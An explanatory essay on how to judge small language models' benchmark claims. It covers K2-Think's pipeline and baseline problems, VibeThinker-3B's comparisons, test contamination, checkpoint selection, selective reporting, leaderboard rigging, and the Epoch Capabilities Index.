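The lab's first complaint was that K2-Think had three attempts at each problem and the other models had one. "K2-Think" in the results table is a pipeline. An external language model reads the problem and writes a plan. The trained 32-billion-parameter model then writes three responses, and an external model compares them in pairs, discards the worse one each time and returns the one that remains. Cheng and colleagues describe the planner as an instruction-tuned language model but don't give its name or size, so readers can't tell how many parameters the whole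 system has.

To their credit, they also tested the parts separately. The averages below come from their scores for each contest.

| Model or system | Micro average | Macro average |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Think, trained model alone | 63.6 | 71.8 |
| with a plan | 66.0 | 74.3 |
| with best-of-3 selection | 66.9 | 75.7 |
| with both (the published result) | 68.0 | 76.6 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron, 32B | 65.8 | 74.0 |
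| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.4 | 77.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2 | 78.5 |

On its own, the trained model scores below both large models it was supposed to match, and below NVIDIA's model of the same size. It passes GPT-OSS-120B only with both the planner and selection. The planner and judge could have helped the other models too, so a fair test would have run them with the same pipeline.

The report also claims that planning shortens answers, by almost 12% on the hardest problems, but its token counts cover only the final response. On AIME 2025 that response averages 24,266 tokens, so three responses use about 73,000, not counting the plan and the judging, compared with an average of 19,151 for GPT-OSS-120B.

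The SRI Lab's next point was that the larger models had not been allowed to do their best. It found that Cheng and colleagues had run GPT-OSS at medium reasoning effort, though the model has a high setting for hard problems. Scores from elsewhere fit this explanation:

| Model and test | In the K2-Think report | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 84.6 | 92.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 81.9 | 90.0 |
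| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 77.0 | 80.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2025 | 74.6 | 91.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA Diamond | 65.5 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, AIME 2025 | 75.4 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, GPQA Diamond | 65.6 | 81.1 |

The GPQA Diamond figures for GPT-OSS in the last column are OpenAI's own, and the rest are from the VibeThinker-3B tables, which label the GPT-OSS rows "high". Replacing just the first two scores raises GPT-OSS-120B's micro average from 67.2 to 69.0, above the full K2-Think pipeline. The lab attributed the gaps for the Qwen3 models to the K2-Think team using outdated versions or measuring their scores too low. Differences between evaluation harnesses may explain some of these gaps, but probably not the 17-point gap on AIME.

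The average weights every problem equally, and the four sets have 30, 30, 30 and 173 problems. The largest set, the hardest part of a collection called Omni-MATH, therefore makes up about 66% of the weight. It is also the only set on which K2-Think beats both large models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.1. In a macro average, which weights the four sets equally, both large models score higher than the full K2-Think pipeline, even with the scores that the K2-Think team measured.

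Omni-MATH is particularly unreliable for this comparison because the SRI Lab found at least 87 of its 173 problems in K2-Think's training data. K2-Think's lead over GPT-OSS-120B in the micro average is about two problems out of 263. If training on those 87 problems helped K2-Think solve three more of them, it would have no lead without that help. The other models may also have been trained on some of these public problems, which is another reason not to base a ranking on them. The lab also found about 22% of the LiveCodeBench problems in K2-Think's training data.

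The report's text contradicts its own table on LiveCodeBench. The text states that K2-Think, at 63.97, significantly outperforms GPT-OSS-20B, at 42.20. In the table, 42.20 is the score for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and GPT-OSS-20B scores 73.22, about 9 points higher than K2-Think.

The SRI Lab also ran K2-Think through the evaluation harness behind *MathArena*, its public collection of contest results. The lab judged K2-Think capable, but well behind GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.1 in mathematics, and behind even GPT-OSS-20B. That last result is consistent with the figures above, where GPT-OSS-20B at high effort scores 91.7 on AIME 2025 and 76.7 on HMMT 2025, while K2-Think's trained model alone scores 77.7 and 66.5.

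The K2-Think team can fairly reply that it called K2-Think a "reasoning system", described the pipeline openly and offered all of it on a public website. Someone choosing between services can reasonably compare a pipeline with a single model if the comparison includes price and waiting time. But the evidence can't support the claim that a 32-billion-parameter model on its own matched the larger ones.

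The other comparison shows that the training worked. The model scored about 72.1 on AIME 2025 after learning from written solutions and 77.7 after reinforcement learning, and the pipeline added the final 3.5 points.

The team doesn't seem to have published a direct answer to the critique or a corrected table. The model card, LLM360's *K2 Think*, still lists the full pipeline's scores under the heading "pass@1, average over 16 runs", although each of those runs selects from three responses.

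MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026), published in January, addressed several of the complaints about the first version without mentioning them. It describes a 70-billion-parameter model whose training data the team had checked for overlap with the tests. The team left two benchmarks out of its comparison with the first K2-Think "to avoid inconsistent comparisons". It also had Artificial Analysis test the new model, which scored 4 points higher on that company's Intelligence Index than the starting model, K2-V2. The gain came mainly from fewer made-up answers (52%, down from 89%, on the company's measure) and better reasoning over long documents (53%, up from 33%). These claims are more modest than those of September 2025 and much easier to believe.

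### VibeThinker-3B and the flagship models

In the abstract of the VibeThinker-3B report, Xu and colleagues make an even bolder comparison than K2-Think's. They write that the model reaches the level of first-tier systems, "matching or exceeding" DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The scores for two of those three models are below, with a dash where the report has none.

| Test | VibeThinker-3B | With CLR | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
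|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 91.4 | 96.7 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 91.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 89.3 | 95.4 | 90.2 | 97.5 |
| BruMO 2025 | 93.8 | 99.2 | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.2 | — | 80.8 | 87.4 |
| OJBench | 38.6 | — | 48.4 | 58.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.2 | 72.9 | 82.4 | 91.9 |
| IFEval | 93.4 | — | 92.6 | — |
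| IFBench | 74.5 | — | 60.7 | 70.4 |

The claim holds up best against DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters to VibeThinker-3B's 3 billion. With one attempt per question, VibeThinker-3B beats DeepSeek V3.2 or comes within 3 points of it on eight of the ten tests. It loses clearly on the other two, OJBench and GPQA Diamond.

The small model beats Gemini 3 Pro on only two of the nine tests with scores for both. One of them is AIME 2026, where its 2.6-point lead is worth less than one of the 30 problems. It trails by almost 22 points on GPQA Diamond. GLM-5 beats it on eight of nine tests, all except IFEval.

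CLR changes the comparison in mathematics, but it breaks the condition about attempts much more severely than K2-Think's pipeline did. Each answer comes from 32 solutions instead of three, and no other model in the table gets the same treatment. Xu and colleagues handled this better than the K2-Think team in that they reported the CLR scores in a separate row. VibeThinker-3B also checks its own work, so there is no unreported second model to add to the parameter count.

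The copied reference scores are a weaker point, since even the one-attempt columns mix harnesses, prompts and token limits. This mixing doesn't necessarily favour VibeThinker-3B. Developers usually publish their own models' best scores, so a score copied from a rival developer is less likely to be too low than one the team measured carelessly itself, as K2-Think's GPT-OSS rows show. But a gap of one or two points between copied scores means very little. It is reasonable to call VibeThinker-3B close to DeepSeek V3.2, but not to call it ahead on AIME 2026 because it scored 94.3 to DeepSeek's 94.2.

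Xu and colleagues best answer doubts about familiar benchmarks with the recent LeetCode contests described earlier. VibeThinker-3B passed 123 of 128 submissions, one more than GPT-5.2 and 12 more than Claude Opus 4.6. Only GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash passed more. According to The Decoder, the contests took place after the model's training had ended.

VibeThinker-3B made four separate attempts at each of 32 problems and passed 123 of the 128 attempts. The Decoder also describes this result, incorrectly, as 123 of 128 problems solved on the first try. Four of the model's five failures came in a single contest, in which seven other models also passed 12 of their 16 attempts. Most likely, all eight models failed the same hard problem. If VibeThinker-3B could in effect solve 31 of the 32 problems, the Wilson interval for its success rate on such problems runs from about 84%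 to 99%. The success rate of GPT-5 mini, which passed ten fewer attempts, falls inside that interval.

The result is still good evidence that VibeThinker-3B can solve new contest problems, but poor evidence of its exact rank. The other models' results seem to come from LeetCode's public ranking of language models, since the team skipped one contest for lack of ranking data. If so, this comparison also mixes test conditions.

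Xu and colleagues are more careful later in the report than in the abstract. They say the result does not imply that a 3-billion-parameter model has matched leading general-purpose systems, and that it may still fall short of them in broad knowledge and in handling open-domain instructions. Their explanation is that reasoning on checkable problems fits into few parameters, while factual knowledge needs many.

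The paper's own table suggests that size only partly explains why VibeThinker-3B trails larger models on GPQA Diamond. Qwen3.5-4B, with just one billion more parameters, scores 76.2, which is 6 points above VibeThinker-3B and only 6 below DeepSeek V3.2. VibeThinker-3B began as a code model, and a different starting model or mix of training data might have left it with more scientific knowledge.

Independent tests would help to settle how close VibeThinker-3B comes to the larger models. *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* describes the published numbers as provider-reported, and the press coverage relied on the same figures. Both VibeThinker-3B and DeepSeek V3.2 are open, so an outsider could test the strongest part of the claim without repeating all ten tests, by running both models through one harness on IMO-AnswerBench and LiveCodeBench with the same number of attempts.

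### One evaluator for both sizes

A small model can come close to much larger ones under equal conditions. On August 17, 2026, Willison reported new results from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, for which one company runs all the tests:

| Model | Parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | not published | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 (max) | 753 billion | 53 |
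| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (max) | 1.7 trillion | 53 |

Qwen 3.8 27B scores one point below models with 28 and 63 times as many parameters. The two open models it was compared with ran at their maximum reasoning effort, unlike GPT-OSS in K2-Think's comparison, which ran below its maximum. All four models used the same harness, and Alibaba did not choose the tests.

The result is also broader than VibeThinker-3B's, because the index at that time covered agent tasks, coding, science and general abilities instead of mostly contest problems. But the score doesn't show how many tokens Qwen 3.8 27B used. A small model that generates several times as many tokens per task loses part of its cost advantage. Qwen 3.8 27B would still fit on hardware that could never hold a model with 1.7 trillion parameters.

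## When the test has influenced the training

Even when one evaluator tests every model under the same conditions, a score can be too high because the test influenced how the developers built the model or what they published. There are four ways this can happen:

1. The training data contain test items or close copies of them (contamination).
2. The same program or template produced both the training items and the test items.
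3. The developers saved copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and kept the one that did best on the test.
4. The developers ran many benchmarks and printed the ones that suited their model.

A test can influence training without anyone having bad intent. For example, a program that collects web pages for training will also collect the exam questions that some pages quote.

### Completing a question from memory

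Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, so they look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the first part of a test question and let them continue. One MATH-500 question asks how many integers *n* > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given the first 40% of the question, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest word for word and then correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, made up a different question about divisors.

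The table shows how often each model completed a question exactly after seeing the first 60% of it, in per cent.

| Test | Items | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

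Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems without seeing the last 40% of the question. Llama managed 2.4%.

AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench came out after the Qwen2.5 models, so they are clean tests. Qwen completed none of their questions. If it were just good at guessing how a mathematics question ends, it would have completed some, so this is strong evidence that it had memorized many of the older questions.

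The result depends on how much of the question the model sees. Given the first 80% of a question, even Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 questions and 10% of AIME 2025 questions, probably because the last few words are often predictable. A completion rate therefore means little without the rate on a clean test for comparison.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found the same pattern in other Qwen models. Given only 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B-Base answered about 60% of MATH-500 correctly, but almost none of AIME 2025. They warn that this method can miss contamination, because a model may have trained on a paraphrase of a question without being able to recite the original.

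These findings matter for both main example reports because both models derive from Qwen2.5. VibeThinker-3B started from a Qwen2.5 model, and NVIDIA's model started from a distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. NVIDIA's mathematics average includes MATH, AMC and AIME 2024, the three sources on which the larger Qwen models showed signs of memorization. The starting model and the trained model have the same early exposure, so subtracting the starting model's score from the trained model's score removes part of the effect of memorization. But training could make a model better at recalling what it had already seen.

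### Why random rewards can raise a score

The random-reward experiments described earlier are the best-known evidence for this possibility. An understated starting score probably explains much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 21-point gain on MATH-500 from random rewards, but perhaps not all of it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty training rewards, notes that the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

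Wu and colleagues think random rewards help the model retrieve memorized answers. The training method stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once that probability exceeds a limit, typically 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never applies. As a result, even with random rewards, training tends to strengthen whatever the model was already confident about, including memorized answers.

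To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps. They trained the same Qwen model on 700 problems of one length and tested it on 300 others. Because the answers are long decimals, the reward gave partial credit for an answer $a$ close to the correct value $b$:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+10^{-6}},\,1\right)$$

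An answer of 10.5 when the correct value is 10 earns 0.725. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards didn't reliably improve the model, and reversed rewards quickly ruined it.

Wu and colleagues go too far in concluding that contamination, and not Qwen's mathematical strength, explains the gains from random rewards. Their arithmetic problems were free of contamination, but the model was also much less confident on them, with typical token probabilities near 0.5. By their own explanation, random rewards should do little when confidence is that low, whether or not the model has memorized anything. A better control would use new problems that are as easy for the model as MATH-500.

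Other results also suggest that memory isn't the whole explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards also raised the scores of Llama and QwQ models. They calculated that the limit on probabilities has too small an effect to teach a model anything useful. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) treats Minerva Math as contaminated, partly because random rewards raised scores on it so much. But in the test by Wu and colleagues, Qwen could complete almost none of the Minerva Math questions, so something other than memory, such as better formatting, may have caused the rise.

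*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, which seems right. Whatever the answer, if a Qwen model gains 15 points on MATH-500, that alone doesn't show that the training taught it mathematics. A similar gain on a newer test would be much better evidence.

### Practising on the same kinds of item

Training can prepare a model for a test without including any of the test's items. NVIDIA trained its model on about 385 puzzles of each of the 96 types in the test, with the same rules, wording and answer format. Memorizing the training answers would help little with new puzzles, so the score is valid for those 96 types. To support a claim about other kinds of puzzle, NVIDIA could have trained on 80 of the types and tested on the other 16.

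An experiment with Olmo 3, a model with public training data, suggests how large the difference can be. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues split several benchmarks in half, trained the model on copies of one half and tested it on both. On ZebraLogic, a grid-puzzle test, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the half it was trained on and 6.5 points on the other. On MuSR, which has reasoning problems based on short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve.

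The researchers call this "shallow generalization" because the model gets better at the benchmark but not at the wider skill. Their evidence that the wider skill doesn't improve is weaker. The related test for ZebraLogic contained science questions, and the model scored close to chance on the one for MuSR, so that test might have missed a real improvement.

NVIDIA's instruction-following score has a similar limitation, because the training prompts resembled IFEval's and the team didn't test the model on IFBench.

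A large drop from IFEval to IFBench can indicate too much practice on IFEval's constraints, but IFBench is also simply harder. Comparing models with similar IFEval scores helps to separate the two. These rows come from the VibeThinker-3B report:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-4B-Instruct | 76.6 | 26.5 | 50.1 |
| Olmo-3-Think | 77.9 | 30.0 | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 | 79.1 | 39.6 | 39.5 |
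| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 84.9 | 51.7 | 33.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 86.3 | 37.6 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.4 | 52.9 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 87.8 | 51.2 | 36.6 |
| GLM-5 | 92.6 | 76.5 | 16.1 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 93.4 | 74.5 | 18.9 |

GLM-4.5-Air looks unusual because it scores 14 points lower on IFBench than the three models closest to it on IFEval, which score about 52. It may have learned IFEval's constraints too narrowly, although the scores come from different harnesses. DeepSeek R1 0528 drops almost 40 points from IFEval to IFBench, but it scores higher on IFBench than the two models just below it on IFEval, so its drop is not evidence of training aimed at IFEval.

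VibeThinker-3B does well on both tests. Xu and colleagues trained it with programs that check format, order, item counts and keywords, and the skill seems to carry over to IFBench. But they don't list the exact constraints, so some could resemble those in IFBench.

### Steering the training by test scores

During training, NVIDIA's team tracked the model's scores on a monitoring set that contained parts of AIME 2024, Codeforces, GPQA Diamond and IFEval, and one of the 96 puzzle types. When these scores dropped or stopped improving, the team sometimes restarted the optimizer and updated the reference copy that keeps the model from changing too fast. During these restarts, it also changed settings or added training data.

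*Scaling Up RL* calls the monitoring set "held-out", which is true in that the model never trained on its answers. But the same tests appear in the final results, so those results are not fully independent of the team's decisions. The headline gains in science and instruction following are the most likely to be affected, because each depends on a single test that was also in the monitoring set, whereas only one of the six mathematics tests was.

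A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose a developer tests $m$ equally good checkpoints, and each score has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best score will on average be too high by

$$\text{inflation} = \sigma\, e_m, \qquad e_5 = 1.16,\quad e_{10} = 1.54,\quad e_{20} = 1.87$$

where $e_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Single runs of NVIDIA's starting model on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 6 points, which is 1.5 for an average of 16 runs. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints would then add about 2.3 points. Testing the chosen checkpoint again with fresh samples removes this luck, but the checkpoint may still happen to suit those 30 problems.

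NVIDIA's gains of about 25 points in science and 20 in instruction following are much too large for this effect to explain. The effect matters more for small gains. Robert and Qader describe a method that raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 36.7 to 43.9 on AIME 2025 at its best checkpoint. At the end of training the score was 41.1, so the gain was 4.4 points instead of 7.2. The last checkpoint isn't always the fairest choice, because training for too long can damage a model. The developer should choose the checkpoint on one set of problems and report its score on another.

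Xu and colleagues chose VibeThinker-3B's checkpoints using what they call "probing sets". This is good practice if the sets contain no test items, but the report doesn't describe their contents.

### From AIME 2024 to AIME 2025

If training improves a model mainly on familiar tests, its gain should shrink on a newer one. Hochlehnert and colleagues found such drops after reinforcement learning and describe them as a sign of overfitting. The starting models also scored lower on AIME 2025, so a trained model's lower score there is not by itself evidence of overfitting. The table therefore compares the gains on each exam for three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 20.7 on AIME 2024 and 8.7 on AIME 2025.

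| Trained model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Gain in 2024 | Gain in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 10.7 | +2.0 | +2.0 |

LIMR and Oat-Zero are the clearest cases. Their gains on AIME 2024 disappeared on AIME 2025, and their starting model could recite the endings of six AIME 2024 problems but none from 2025. Among the models trained from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose gains appear in an earlier table, STILL-3 and FastCuRL kept only part of their gains on AIME 2025. DeepScaleR scored almost 7 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, but its gain was about the same on both, so it shows no sign of overfitting.

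These comparisons can't prove that contamination caused the drops, because each exam has only 30 problems and weak models can solve fewer problems on a harder exam. Hochlehnert and colleagues also argue that supervised training on written solutions generalizes better than reinforcement learning. The results mostly support this. OpenThinker's gain over an ordinary instruction-tuned model was about 18 points on both exams, but OpenR1's fell from 36 points to 28.

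NVIDIA's model does fairly well by this measure. Tu and colleagues tested it under their own settings and got 45.6 on AIME 2024 and 33.9 on AIME 2025. Compared with the independent scores given earlier for its starting model, it gained roughly 14 to 17 points on AIME 2024, which was in the monitoring set, and 10 to 12 on AIME 2025, which was not. Monitoring and contamination may have added a few points to the AIME 2024 score, but most of the gain also appears on AIME 2025.

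### Choosing the columns and rigging a ranking

A developer can also influence a results table after training, by choosing which scores to publish. OpenThinker2 scored 15 to 23 points higher than its predecessor, OpenThinker, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, but 4 to 9 points lower on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The average gain is 17.7 points over the first three tests and 5.6 over all six. Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that the model got worse on tests missing from its developers' announcement, and they suspect that the choice of training data favoured the tests in the announcement.

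Someone could try to top a ranking dishonestly by training a model on the tests. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tests the model would have to be trained on under different ways of combining scores. They assume that training on a test raises the model's score on that test to 100% and leaves its other scores unchanged.

With an ordinary average, the cheapest strategy is to train on the tests with the most room for improvement. If $G_{(1)}$ is the largest possible gain, $G_{(2)}$ the next and so on, and the model's average over $m$ tests is $\Delta$ points behind the leader's, the number of tests needed is

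$$k = \min\left\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} G_{(i)} \ge m\Delta\right\}$$

In the VibeThinker-3B table, Phi4-Reasoning-Plus (with the corrected GPQA Diamond score) trails VibeThinker-3B on all ten tests, by 22 points on average and 220 in total. Perfect scores on four of them (OJBench, IMO-AnswerBench, HMMT25 and IFBench) would add 237 points and put it ahead on average. If the ranking counted wins instead, it would need to win five tests to draw level.

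Gordienko and colleagues did the same calculation for each model in two large collections, MMLU with 22 models and BIG-Bench Hard with 4,507. The table gives the number of tests that the median model would need. Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if it matches or beats each rival on at least half of the tests.

| How the ranking combines scores | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
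|---|---|---|
| Average | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is the hardest to rig because a huge improvement on one test can only add wins on that test. But it depends on which other models are in the ranking, which is one reason HELM Capabilities, a newer Stanford leaderboard, switched to average scores in 2025.

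Assuming perfect scores on rigged tests makes rigging look easier than it is. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of ZebraLogic, its accuracy on those puzzles rose by only 11.5 points. On the other hand, a developer whose model is already near the top needs to rig far fewer tests than the developer of a typical model, and has more reason to try.

### How well the remedies work

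The most common remedy is to delete training documents that share text with a test. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, searched the training data for runs of eight matching words or tokens. It scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 in its results, so an outsider who tests the models on another benchmark may be using contaminated items. The paper acknowledges that the search can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

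Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for near copies of test problems, meaning items that are worded differently but teach a model to solve the same problem. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in a Codeforces test set and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The best standard filter removed 6.5% of the near copies of Codeforces problems, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, all the filters together removed under 1%.

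Contamination can raise scores substantially even when its rate is low. In *K2-Horizon*, the most contaminated dataset had matches in 0.026% of its documents. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that near copies make up about 0.04% of training items, and adding them at that rate raised scores on unseen MuSR problems by 10 to 11 points. Both rates are tiny, though the first counts documents with matches and the second counts near copies among training items.

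VibeThinker-3B's training data could have the same weakness. Xu and colleagues removed samples that shared runs of words with the tests, but they also created many training problems by rewriting existing ones. If an original resembled a test item, a rewritten version could pass the filter. There is no evidence that this happened, but their report doesn't describe a check for it.

New exams and date windows protect a test only until the next models train on its questions. A new exam can also contain a familiar problem in different words. A date window works only if the developer honestly reports when the training data ends, including any solutions written by other models. A very recent window also leaves few problems, such as the 32 LeetCode problems used to test VibeThinker-3B.

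Private tests make it much harder to train directly on the questions. They don't prevent checkpoint selection, because a developer who can submit many versions of a model can keep the one that scores best. Outsiders also can't check a private test for wrong answers.

When training data are public, the most direct check is to search them for test items. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test items, word for word, in the data for Olmo's reinforcement learning, and the Olmo team has since fixed the error. The SRI Lab found test items in K2-Think's data in a similar way. When the data are secret, Tu and colleagues recommend giving the model partial questions of several lengths and including at least one test on which it shows no sign of memorization. Either check costs far less than training the model.

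## What a few benchmarks can show about general capability

A results table covers ten tests or so, but most readers want to know how a model will do on tasks that aren't in it. The argument that takes them there usually goes like this:

1. The model scores high on tests of mathematics, code and science.
2. So it has the skills that those tests are named after.
3. Models with those skills tend to be good at most other things.
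4. So this model is probably good at most other things, or "generally capable".

Even sound scores on a few benchmarks may not show general capability. There is good evidence that abilities are correlated across ordinary general-purpose models, but it is much less clear that this holds for a small model whose developers trained it on the skills the benchmarks test.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

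Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A vocabulary quiz, for example, might measure vocabulary well but intelligence poorly. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that AI researchers mostly report a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself. Users care whether a model can do the mathematics needed to file taxes or price insurance, but contest problems are only indirect evidence of that.

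Kearns suggests combining many tests of the same skill, so that a wrong answer key in one and contamination in another partly cancel out. This works only for flaws that differ between tests. All five mathematics tests in the VibeThinker-3B table score only the final answer, so averaging them can't show whether the model writes sound proofs.

Another approach is to look at what each question demands. The ADeLe Team rates questions on 18 scales, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences, and compares the ratings with what the test's designers claimed to measure. The overlap was small for all 14 benchmarks. SciBench, a set of science problems, had the highest overlap at 40%, followed by Omni-MATH at 33%. MATH had 17%, and nine of the 14 had 0%, including one called "Reasoning".

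The team doesn't define these percentages, but they match the number of abilities both claimed and measured divided by the number either claimed or measured. For MATH, that is one out of six. The SAT's 0% sounds worse than it is, because its lists of claimed and measured abilities contain only two abilities in total, and the result depends on how the team read each designer's description. The comparison is still useful because it shows that a mathematics test also measures several abilities nobody mentioned, and a model can gain points by improving at any of them.

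### Correlations between benchmarks

The usual way to check whether skills go together is to rank the same models on two tests and compare the rankings. With $n$ models and no ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

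Epoch AI calculated the correlation between model rankings for every pair among 15 benchmarks (its page also gives the number as 17), which it sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories. So a model that does well in mathematics usually does well in coding too, and the category makes little difference. But a correlation of 0.68 still leaves more than half of the variation in one ranking unexplained by the other ($1 - 0.68^2 = 0.54$).

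Epoch AI warns that differences in the models' ages push these figures up. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order. A small invented example shows how strong the effect can be:

| Model | Rank on test 1 | Rank on test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New A | 1 | 3 |
| New B | 2 | 2 |
| New C | 3 | 1 |
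| Old A | 4 | 6 |
| Old B | 5 | 5 |
| Old C | 6 | 4 |

The new models rank in opposite orders on the two tests, and so do the old ones, yet the correlation across all six models is 0.54. Someone who relied on that figure to choose between the new models would be badly misled. Individual correlations can also be far off because some of Epoch AI's benchmark pairs have as few as five models in common.

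The ten small reference models in the VibeThinker-3B report make a more relevant sample, because they came out within about 14 months of each other. These are the rank correlations between their AIME 2025 scores and their scores on five other tests, with the corrected GPQA Diamond score for Phi4-Reasoning-Plus:

| Test | Correlation with AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| HMMT25 | 0.89 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 0.73 |
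| IFBench | 0.71 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.66 |
| IFEval | 0.24 |

With only ten models, these figures are very rough. The 95% interval for LiveCodeBench runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, and the two tests of instruction following differ oddly widely. But the low figure for IFEval clearly comes from models such as OpenReasoning-Nemotron, which ranks fourth of the ten on AIME 2025 and last on IFEval.

Large general-purpose models look more consistent. Eight of them have both an AIME 2025 score in the VibeThinker-3B report and a score on General365, the set of hard problems needing only school-level knowledge. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.86. Liu and colleagues, who built General365, conclude from its low scores that models' reasoning depends heavily on the domain. The low scores don't show that by themselves, since the team filtered out the easy problems. If reasoning were so tied to its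 domain, the best models in contest mathematics shouldn't also come out on top here, and mostly they do. (The eight include two from the older Gemini 2.5 generation, which raises the correlation somewhat.)

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses these correlations to give each model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method, which resembles chess ratings. Each model $m$ has an ability $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$, which determines how quickly scores rise as ability grows. An S-shaped curve connects them, and in its standard form the expected score is

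$$s_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a multiple-choice test, the score curve would start at the guessing rate instead of zero. The fitting program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known scores at once.

The main attraction is that two models need not have taken the same test. Suppose there are two benchmarks, X and Y, both with a slope of 1, and three models:

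| Model | Score on X | Score on Y | Fitted ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| B | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| C | not tested | 50% | 2 |

Only the differences between capability and difficulty matter, so we can set the difficulty of X to 0. Model A scores 50% on X, so its capability is also 0. Model B scores 73% on X, so its capability is 1. B scores only 27% on Y, so the difficulty of Y is 2. Model C scores 50% on Y, so its capability is also 2. Models A and C have no test in common, but the method ranks C higher and predicts that A would score 12% on Y and C would score 88% on X.

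The 2025 paper combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, and the current index uses 41, according to Epoch AI. Unlike the Artificial Analysis index, the current index doesn't require anyone to choose weights by hand. It is also better suited to tracking long-term trends, because new benchmarks can be added as models reach the ceilings of old ones.

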